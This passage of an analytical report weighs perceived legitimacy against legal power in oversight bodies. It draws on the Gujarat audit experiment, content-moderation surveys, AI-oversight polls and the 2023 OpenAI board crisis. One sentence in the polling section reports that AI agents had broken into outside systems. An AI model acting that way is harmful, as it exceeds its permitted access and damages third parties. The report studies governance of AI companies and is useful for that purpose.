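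The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not simply come from better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. Some false reporting continued, as 39 per cent of the particle readings that auditors reported were just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

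About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits was only 2.7 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 2.7. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest plants.

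The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains why. When its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10 per cent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. Accurate reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. This fits the argument about the consequences of defiance well, although the dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make.

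The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The higher fee alone is unlikely to have made auditors honest, because doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more per plant and they received only about 21,000 more. Independent auditors might have achieved much less if nobody had checked their work.

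The experiment also supports the conclusion of the moral seduction argument more strongly than its psychological explanation. An auditor who invents a reading knows that he has invented it. The same firms reported very differently under the two systems, which suggests that much of the bias was deliberate, or at least easy to drop once honesty was rewarded.

### What Gujarat shows about perception

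Duflo and colleagues measured reports and emissions, but did not ask plant managers whether they thought the new auditors were fairer or more entitled to judge them. Random assignment makes auditors more independent, but it also makes them look more neutral, and neutrality is one of the four things that Tyler says people look for in an authority. Greater perceived fairness could therefore have contributed to the fall in pollution. If it had been the main cause, however, plants slightly over the limit would probably have improved too, and there is little sign that they did.

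The regulator's legal powers also stayed the same. The experiment shows that independent, well-checked information can make existing powers more effective. It cannot show what would have happened if the regulator had been powerless, but the response of the dirtiest plants suggests that little would have changed.

In a companion paper that looks at reputation more directly, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors working under the old system. They found that a few honest auditors survived in a market that seemed to reward leniency. Plants that hired a more accurate auditor (at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th) were about 22 per cent less likely to suffer a costly penalty, even after the researchers controlled for the pollution the regulator had previously found at each plant.

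Plants may have paid for a good name to keep the regulator away, which would fit the argument about borrowed credibility. The researchers think instead that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show that they were clean, in which case the reputation carried real information. With only 17 auditors, the results are too imprecise to settle the matter. Under either interpretation, the auditors' reputation mattered because it influenced a regulator who could close the plant.

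### Powers need people to use them

Supporters of the legitimacy view reasonably reply that a legal power has no effect until somebody uses it. An inspector who orders a plant to close needs a clerk to process the order and an engineer to disconnect the supply. David Hume made the same point about governments in the eighteenth century, arguing that a tyrant can rule his subjects by force but must secure his soldiers' obedience some other way.

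Gujarat also supports the reply. Under the old system, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that failed to submit an audit. Yet false reports were routine, and roughly three in ten of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, though some of them disputed that they had to. The regulator thought the reports were worthless, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them. The reform worked partly because the regulator's leaders were willing to try it. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, they formally approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not put them into effect until January 2015.

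India has since extended the idea to the whole country. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) call for random assignment of auditors but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's prevails. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant, and that the boards often depend on other authorities to carry out closures. A former chairman of Bihar's pollution board said that the pollution authorities will have to act on whatever auditors find. Independent auditors can't make up for a board that lacks the staff or the will to act.

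According to this reply, a regulator can survive the contempt of plant managers if officials, judges and the electricity company accept its orders. Defenders of the power view can accept this and still deny that the people being overseen need to respect the regulator. They can add that officials may enforce an order because it is their job and they expect their colleagues to do the same, without having a view on whether the regulator deserves its authority. Some stops can also be decided in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a set amount, so nobody needs the courage to order a halt during a panic.

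Inside a company, however, the people who must carry out an overseer's order are often the people the order restrains. A safety board that orders a halt to a product launch relies on the company's engineers to stop it. The board could go to court, but the launch might be over before a judge ruled. The legitimacy view's reply is therefore much stronger for an overseer whose powers come only from a company's charter than for a state regulator. An overseer's powers may also have to begin with consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision started as an agreement among the banks and that statute made it binding only later.

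### Where the two views part

The two views disagree about whether power or legitimacy comes first. If reputation follows power, a new overseer should gain respect after it wins some disputes, and a popularity campaign beforehand should achieve little. If legitimacy comes first, an overseer that uses strong powers before people accept it should face evasion and attempts to abolish it.

Tyler's theory predicts that managers will comply more with an overseer that listens to them, even if its powers and funding do not change, whereas the power view predicts that they will comply more if the overseer becomes independent of them, even if they like it no better. The evidence from Gujarat comes close to testing the second prediction, but the test is incomplete without a survey of the managers.

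The two views differ most on what happens when staff or investors rebel against an overseer's decision. On the legitimacy view, the outcome depends on whether they believe the overseer had the right to decide. On the power view, it depends on whether they can leave, withdraw funding or remove the overseer, however sincere their objections.

| Overseer | If perceived legitimacy matters more | If legal power and independent funding matter more |
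|---|---|---|
| High reputation, weak powers | Insiders mostly follow its decisions, including unwelcome ones | Insiders follow cheap decisions and ignore expensive ones, while the organisation enjoys the credibility |
| Low reputation, strong powers | Insiders comply on paper, evade where they can and press for its abolition | Insiders complain but comply, and in time come to take it for granted |
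| Insiders revolt | The decision fails, even if lawful, unless the overseer can persuade them that it had the right to make it | The decision holds if rebels have nowhere to go and cannot remove the overseer, and fails if they can |

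## Does the public accept unwelcome decisions from experts?

If perceived legitimacy makes decisions last, a respected decision-maker should be able to make unwelcome decisions and keep most of its standing. Survey researchers can test this by describing the same decision to different people and changing who supposedly made it. The two closest experiments concern content moderation, in which social media companies remove posts or label them misleading. Like AI safety, content moderation involves private companies, disputed judgments and outside experts whom most people have never heard of.

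### An experiment with random decisions

Pan and colleagues recruited US Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 93 of them. To find posts that divide people, they asked a separate group of 56 users about 58 posts containing possible hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation, and chose nine, mostly from among the most disputed.

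Each participant judged four decisions, one each from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users. The expert panel resembled bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board. Participants first said what they thought should happen to a post, then learned who had ruled on it and whether it had been removed or left up. The researchers had invented the decisions, picking the outcomes at random, and told participants this only at the end.

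Participants then rated the decider on five statements, each with a five-point scale: that they were satisfied with how it had handled the decision, that it could be trusted, that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should be the authority on such decisions. Most of the wording came from Gibson's research on courts. The five answers add up to a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

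The expert panel scored 1.14 points above the average of the four deciders and 1.81 above the algorithm. It beat the jury by 1.68 points, although the researchers had expected people to prefer a jury of their peers. Its lead of 1.02 points over the contractor could be due to chance. Agreement with the outcome made a bigger difference. Each step up a five-point scale, from complete disagreement to complete agreement, added 1.87 points.

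For example, suppose a user strongly believes a post should come down, but an algorithm leaves it up. She would rate an expert panel that made the same decision about 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. If the algorithm had taken the post down, she would have moved four steps up the agreement scale, and her rating would have been about 7.5 points higher. A user with a mild preference would move only two steps, but the resulting gain of about 3.7 points is still twice the gain from replacing the algorithm with experts. Who makes the decision matters more than the decision itself only to a user with no opinion about the post.

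The surveys after *Bush v. Gore* could not separate cause from effect. In this study, chance determined whether people got the outcome they wanted, so the outcome must have affected their view of the decider. One of the five statements was about satisfaction with the decision, which could exaggerate the effect, but the researchers got consistent results when they analysed each statement separately.

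If respected deciders have goodwill to draw on, an unwelcome decision should also lower their perceived legitimacy less than it lowers that of others. Pan and colleagues found no sign of this. Each step of disagreement lowered the expert panel's legitimacy about as much as the average decider's (the difference was 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.25), although a study of 93 people could easily miss a small protective effect. Gibson could fairly reply that a panel people have just read about in a few lines has no goodwill to draw on, but a new safety overseer has none either.

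### Why people preferred the panel

Participants also said which deciders they trusted most and least, and why. The expert panel came first, with 41 per cent calling it the most trustworthy and only 9 per cent the least. Half of those who trusted it most cited its members' training and knowledge. Almost nobody mentioned independence from Facebook; only 8 per cent of those who thought the panel the most impartial decider gave this as a reason.

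Independence may still matter. A quarter of all participants feared that contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, while just 2 per cent said anything similar about the experts. People may have assumed that a panel of experts would be independent. If so, an overseer would gain little by advertising its independence but could lose a lot if the public found out that the company chose and paid its members.

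Participants did not trust a decider just because they thought it impartial. About half thought the algorithm was the most impartial decider, but slightly more called it the least trustworthy (34 per cent) than the most trustworthy (30 per cent). Many thought it could not understand context. Some wanted to know more about the panel before trusting it, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

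### Asking people to suppose they disagree

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger and more representative sample of 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023. They asked about hypothetical juries that decide whether online content is harmfully misleading, and told participants to suppose that they disagreed with each jury's decision.

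Each participant rated 20 juries on five similar statements, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The researchers varied who was on the jury, its size, whether its members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the content with one another. For comparison, they included an algorithm, the head of the social media company and a coin flip. Expert juries always had three members with professional qualifications.

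| Who decides | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as health professionals for medical claims | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Three laypeople, nationally representative | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
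| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The ratings are for juries whose members took no test and did not discuss the content. Domain experts scored highest, but people who imagined disagreeing with them rated their authority barely above neutral on average. The head of the company scored 1.39 points lower than the experts, about the same as a coin flip.

That comparison matters for AI companies, where the chief executive often decides if there is no independent overseer. However, the experiment cannot show whether people objected to the company head because he has a commercial interest in the decision, lacks the experts' specialist knowledge, or decides alone. Neither experiment varied who appointed or paid the experts, so neither tested structural independence separately.

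### When laypeople match experts

Lay juries could close the gap. Increasing a jury from three members to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it from 30 to 3,000 did not raise it further. A knowledge test also raised ratings. Discussion added 0.16 points to the rating of domain experts and about as much for most other juries, but less for journalists and almost nothing for politically balanced juries of three untested members.

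These gains were largely additive. A nationally representative jury of 30 people who had passed the test and could discuss the content scored 4.21, and a politically balanced one scored 4.15. Both scores were level with that of domain experts who worked separately. Domain experts who could talk to each other scored about 4.33, but when participants chose between pairs of juries, they picked the best lay juries and these experts equally often, about two-thirds of the time.

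Political party affected views of experts much more than views of laypeople. Republicans rated expert juries lower than Democrats did, but still above basic lay juries. When Martel and colleagues gave lay juries all the improvements, Republicans preferred the lay juries to expert ones, Democrats still preferred the expert juries, and independents rated the two about equally.

The test raised Republicans' ratings of lay juries as well, so they did value knowledge. The researchers conclude that Republicans doubt experts because of who they are rather than what they know. A safety overseer whose members all come from the same professional or political circle could therefore be highly qualified and still be distrusted by much of the country. Adding a representative group of citizens who have been tested on their knowledge might help more than appointing another expert.

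### What credentials are worth

The advantage of experts looks much larger in the second experiment. The gap between domain experts and an algorithm was 1.20 points on a scale with a range of 6 (20 per cent), compared with 1.81 points out of 20 (9 per cent) in the Facebook experiment. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Martel and colleagues never showed participants any posts or decisions. Participants had only an imagined disagreement to be angry about, so they could concentrate on who was deciding. In a real dispute people can see the decision, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

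Credentials therefore help, but not enough to make most people accept a decision they strongly dislike. This fits Tyler's account better than it may seem to, because neither experiment let participants put their case to the decider or hear its reasons. Pan and colleagues deliberately kept their descriptions of the deciders short. The results count against relying on an impressive membership list, but provide little evidence about whether an overseer can win people over by listening to them.

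The public may defer more to experts on technical safety than on moderation. The Facebook results suggest that people without a view of the right outcome are the most likely to be influenced by who decides. Most people have an opinion about an offensive post, but few have one about whether a company has properly tested an AI system for dangerous abilities. Engineers and managers are less likely to defer, since they usually do have a view and have far more at stake than someone reading about a stranger's post.

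Both studies also measured only what people said. No participant had to obey a decision, and nobody could appeal, resign or take their business elsewhere. What people say may not predict what they do. In the Australian nursing-home study, perceived fairness did not clearly predict improvement. Martel and colleagues suggest that future studies look at behaviour, for example whether users complain less about decisions by a respected jury or stop posting misleading content.

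### Who Americans want to check AI

Polls on AI mainly measure whether people want oversight, and large majorities do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 per cent of American adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80 per cent supported federal power to block a risky system.

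The public has much less confidence in the companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Verasight survey, 43 per cent thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

Americans also rate politicians poorly on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But few Americans think either party would handle AI better, and 67 per cent disapprove of President Trump's performance on it, according to Ortutay and Sanders's (2026) Associated Press report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing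 too fast*.

This leaves an opening for independent experts, and the figures most often quoted in their favour come from Fathom's *AI Governance*. It reports that 71 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts on AI, compared with 61 per cent for technology companies, 51 per cent for federal agencies and 37 per cent for elected officials. The online survey covered 2,036 people in January and February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.

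Fathom has an interest in the result because it campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed or designated expert bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set safety criteria. Several US states have now passed laws about IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* calls them "a key component of Fathom's governance efforts". Its press release *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* linked the 2026 findings to bills that state lawmakers were then considering.

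Kalkar and colleagues cite earlier Fathom polling from 2025, in which 67 per cent had a positive impression of IVOs and 70 per cent thought they were an important first step. Few respondents can have heard of IVOs before the survey, so their answers probably depended heavily on how the questions described them. The general preference for independent experts is more believable, because Quinnipiac and Verasight also found strong support for independent checks, whereas the evidence of support for IVOs in particular comes from Fathom's own polling.

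Fathom's figure of 61 per cent for technology companies also seems high compared with Quinnipiac's finding that only 24 per cent have a lot of trust or some trust in AI company leaders. People may think better of a company whose products they use than of the people who run it. The Quinnipiac poll also came later, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. A percentage for "trust" means little without the exact wording of the question.

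*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* shows how much the list of answers offered in a survey matters. For this study, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Seventy-eight per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or higher on a ten-point scale. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above".

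The researchers took this answer to mean no opinion, although some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Of those who chose another answer, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. An independent body of experts was not an option. The question was about running AI systems, so someone who trusts a partnership to operate them might still want a different body to check its work.

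### Support for oversight is not yet acceptance of a decision

None of these polls covers an actual overseer, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR or the trust that appoints directors at the AI company Anthropic. There also appears to be no published experiment on whether people would accept an unwelcome ruling from an independent AI overseer.

The closest evidence is a survey experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed participants pairs of proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked at the national or international level.

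Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They favored government authority over company authority by only about a quarter of that margin. As with the Facebook posts, people seem to have cared more about what a regulator would do than about who it was. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments as regulators, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, participants overall had no clear preference between governments and companies.

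Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches their preferences, but their experiment did not measure compliance. It also did not include an independent body or a specific decision that participants might dislike. Researchers could run a better test by describing an overseer, varying who funds it, and telling participants that it has delayed or approved a particular product. They could then ask whether the company should be able to overrule the overseer, and preferably give participants a chance to act on their view, such as by signing a petition.

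Polls give some idea of how mentioning a drawback changes people's answers. Axios reported that in the 2026 Fathom survey, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47 to 34 per cent when it would require the United States to give up some control. The Quinnipiac question also mentioned a drawback, slower AI development, and support was still 86 per cent.

But many Americans would not consider slower development a drawback. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 per cent think AI is developing too fast and only 8 per cent think it is developing too slowly. About eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). If a safety overseer delayed a powerful new system, most of the public would probably be pleased, so the delay would not test the overseer's legitimacy with them.

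Much of the public would be more likely to object to an approval than to a veto. An overseer that examined a powerful system and declared it safe would be asking worried people to trust its judgment over their own instincts, and the moderation experiments suggest that its credentials would persuade only some of them. People might also object to a veto if it took away a product they used every day. Otherwise, the people most likely to resent a veto are the company's staff and investors, whom none of these polls specifically surveyed.

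## Can staff and investors undo a lawful board decision?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, under pressure from the company's staff and largest investor, the board agreed to take him back. A law firm later found that the board had acted within its discretion in dismissing him.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a business that could raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization. In its announcement of the chief executive's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) pointed out that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no shares. They therefore had no financial reason to go easy on him. But although the board had strong formal authority over the business, the business relied heavily on funding from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion.

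### From dismissal to reversal

The board had six members. Two executives, Altman and Greg Brockman, would lose their seats. Brockman was the company's president and the board's chairman. The other four members were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On Thursday 16 November, these four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

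The board announced the decision on Friday. It said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. It expected Brockman to give up the chair and stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures.

Over the weekend the company's executives urged the directors to resign, and hundreds of employees posted messages of support for Altman online. At one meeting the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled under oath in October 2025 that Toner replied it would be consistent (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. It also replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman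 back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and the staff had written to the board. In the letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they threatened to follow the two men unless all the directors resigned and reinstated them. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. Early reports counted just over 500 signatures. By the end of the day 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023).

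After Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four directors still supported the dismissal, so the board could lawfully have upheld it. The board gave in on Tuesday 21 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

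### The directors' case

The directors said little at the time, but they have since given a fairly detailed account. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had for years obstructed the board by "withholding information, misrepresenting things" and sometimes lying outright, Fortune (2024) reported. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and had lied to other directors to try to get her removed after she published a paper that criticised OpenAI.

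A blog post, *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, checks these claims against the public record as of 2024 and finds some better supported than others. Altman did not deny the ChatGPT story, but said that the company had expected little from the launch and that the underlying model had been available for about eight months. OpenAI said the fund was in his name for convenience and gave him no financial interest. The claims about safety processes and the attempt to remove Toner would be the most serious if true, but they rested on testimony, with no published documents to support them. Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

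More testimony emerged when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to a live report by Lopatto (2026), McCauley described "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" among staff who copied Altman. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right (The American Lawyer, *Litigators of the Week*, 2026).

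The other main source is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board's statement had given its reasons accurately, and the cause was a loss of trust in Altman, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

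Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, chose the law firm. The company never published the full report. But the old directors had asked the two men to serve, and the summary contains findings that each side could use.

The finding about safety means only that the directors did not use the dismissal to stop a particular product. They were defending their access to information, without which their other powers were of little use. A part-time board learns most of what it knows from the chief executive. If Toner's account is accurate, the directors could not tell whether the safety processes worked and would have had trouble judging any later danger.

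They also had reasons for secrecy. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions "disappear". Most of the screenshots had come from Murati, so publishing the evidence would probably have exposed her. The directors were also under pressure. In December 2023, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

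### Did staff doubt the directors' competence?

The letter called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", said they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and asked for a "qualified board". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was also critical, testifying in 2026 that the affair was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

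These judgments all came after the dismissal, from people who disliked or regretted it. In the Facebook experiment by Pan and colleagues, people gave lower ratings to whoever had made a decision they opposed, and the staff may have done the same. Sutskever was one of the most respected scientists in the field, but his vote for the dismissal does not seem to have persuaded his colleagues. Professional standing may have helped D'Angelo, who ran a technology company and kept his seat despite casting the same vote as Toner and McCauley. Or he may have kept it simply because people wanted some continuity.

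### Did the procedure and the silence cause the revolt?

WilmerHale found that the board had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. According to Tyler's theory, people look for these steps, and the letter's signatories complained about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman".

The investigation behind the decision was thin. Sutskever's memo repeated a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several other people named in the memo, because "it didn't occur to me". When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed an internal review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, he said he had thought he knew at the time but realised in hindsight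 that he did not. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

People with different interests all complained that the board would not explain itself. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from the directors. Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless it showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board's silence is therefore a better-supported cause of the revolt than any lack of credentials.

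Murati does not fit this explanation easily. She knew the allegations in detail because she had supplied much of the material, but she still signed the letter. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati did not see that her own support would have done so. "She didn't realize that she was the wind," Toner said. Murati testified that her complaints had been entirely about management. An explanation from the directors might have won over some staff, but staff would have taken more notice of an executive they already trusted.

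### Money, loyalty and fear

Employees were expecting to sell some of their shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Toner said this made the company's survival especially important to them, Gizmodo reported. The motive is plausible, and it would have applied to nearly everyone at once, which helps to explain why so many signed the threat to leave for Microsoft. It is hard to prove, because staff who loved Altman also had reason to sign. Signing also didn't require employees to give anything up. They might have lost their OpenAI shares if they had left, but a successful threat would protect those shares.

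Loyalty to Altman was certainly one reason employees signed. Brockman and the three others resigned before anyone had publicly offered them a job, which is stronger evidence of loyalty than a signature. Toner thinks fear mattered too, and said employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics. By Monday evening, a wavering employee could see that Altman would soon be running either OpenAI or a new group at Microsoft, and that most colleagues had already signed. The first few hundred signatures are therefore better evidence of what staff thought of the board than the last few hundred.

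The directors had not foreseen any of this. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, testified that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

### Microsoft's offer

Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire him, Brockman and potentially much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop the two men from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

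Staff were already angry when the offer came. They had protested all weekend, and Altman and Murati were discussing when to send the letter the night before it appeared. The offer made the staff's threat to leave more credible, because they could now go together and keep working with the same colleagues and managers. Otherwise, seven hundred people would each have had to find a new employer, and many might have reconsidered.

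Microsoft's offer to hire everyone also changed what the directors could achieve by standing firm. Murati had told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and Toner's remark about the mission suggests that at least one of them would have accepted the company's collapse. That makes some sense if the collapse stops or slows work that the directors think is in untrustworthy hands. But after the offer, the same people would have done much the same work under Altman, outside the nonprofit's control. Microsoft had also secured access to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Nadella said that if OpenAI had imploded, the technology "all just doesn't disappear".

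Poor procedure was probably the main reason the revolt was so large, and the option of moving to Microsoft the main reason it succeeded. The staff did not accept the board's right to decide, and they also had somewhere else to go. Both views of why decisions hold therefore predict this result, so the case is not evidence for one over the other.

### Google's council of 2019

Google staff got an overseer dissolved with far less effort. In March 2019 the company announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on AI ethics, with no power to block or change products. Employees objected most to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some critics also objected to the head of a drone company because of her ties to the military. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James,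 and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

OpenAI's staff mainly said that the directors were doing their job badly, whereas the complaint at Google was about who should have the job, which a better procedure would not have resolved. The signatories at Google were about 2 per cent of its roughly 100,000 workers, compared with 97 per cent at OpenAI. That small share was enough because the council had no powers, no budget of its own and no defenders inside the company, and Google could end the embarrassment by closing it.

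Google seems to have chosen James partly to include conservative views. The moderation experiments suggest that including a range of political views could improve an overseer's standing with the public, since many Republicans distrust expert panels because of who is on them. But at Google it lost the council the support of some staff. For an overseer that must satisfy both the public and staff, there may be no set of members acceptable to both.

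### How the dismissal fares on the three tests

People obeyed the dismissal for about two days. Altman left his job on Friday, but by Sunday night he and Murati were messaging about her having rehired him while she was still interim chief executive. The formal reversal took four days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The new directors inherited the old board's legal authority over the company, including the right to dismiss Altman again. In return for giving in, the old board got Altman to come back without a board seat and submit to an outside investigation. He regained the seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended and the new board expressed full confidence in him. At the same time, the board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These results were modest for directors who had set out to remove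 him, but they would not have happened if the board had done nothing.

### When insiders can overrule a board

A board has legal power over a company, but it cannot stop the staff from leaving. This matters little at a chemical plant, because workers who leave cannot take the reactors with them. An AI company's staff also need expensive equipment, but in 2023 OpenAI's largest investor already had the computers and was willing to hire them.

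Insiders can outweigh an overseer's formal authority when they are hard to replace, can act together, and have a backer who will let them continue the work elsewhere, provided the overseer has something to lose if they leave. All of these conditions held at OpenAI. Without the backer, the board might have survived even with most of the staff against it, though perhaps with a badly weakened company. OpenAI's current safety committee and the trust that appoints directors at Anthropic could be vulnerable in the same way. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, distinguishes having the legal right to intervene from actually intervening.

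Insiders' opinions matter less when an order needs little cooperation. A board can refuse to sign a contract or withhold approval for a purchase even if every engineer objects. Replacing a chief executive depends heavily on cooperation, because the new one can't run the company unless people agree to work for them.

### What a better-prepared board could have changed

The directors could have avoided most of the procedural failures. They could have hired outside lawyers before the dismissal to interview the people named in Sutskever's memo. But such a review could have taken months, as WilmerHale's did, and Altman might have found out and organised his supporters, which is what Sutskever feared. As a compromise, the directors could have suspended him while the lawyers worked and told staff when to expect the findings. A suspension would have been easier to defend than a permanent dismissal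 with one sentence of explanation, and it would have given Altman the hearing he never had.

The board also needed a successor who would defend the decision. It appointed Murati without securing her public support, and after two days replaced her with someone most of the staff had never worked with. If the directors had asked her on Thursday to back the dismissal publicly and she had refused, they would have known they were not ready to act.

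The board could also have chosen a better time. Sutskever had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several departures gave him that majority. They also left the board small and short of experience, just before a share sale that gave every employee a reason to want stability. Filling the empty seats first with people who had run large organisations would have strengthened the board's position, although the new directors might have voted against removing Altman.

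Preparation would have helped least with Microsoft. Nadella thought a director should have called him before the announcement. A call might have softened his reaction, but Microsoft would still have had $13 billion at stake and a strong interest in keeping Altman away from competitors. The board also could not have forbidden its staff to leave, because California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. The time to bargain over what Microsoft would do in a dispute was when OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment, but by then OpenAI already needed the money.

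## When do independent directors say no?

Few boards confront a chief executive as openly as OpenAI's did. But ordinary companies have relied on independent directors for decades, so researchers have thousands of boards to study. An independent director is a board member with no management role and no material tie to the company.

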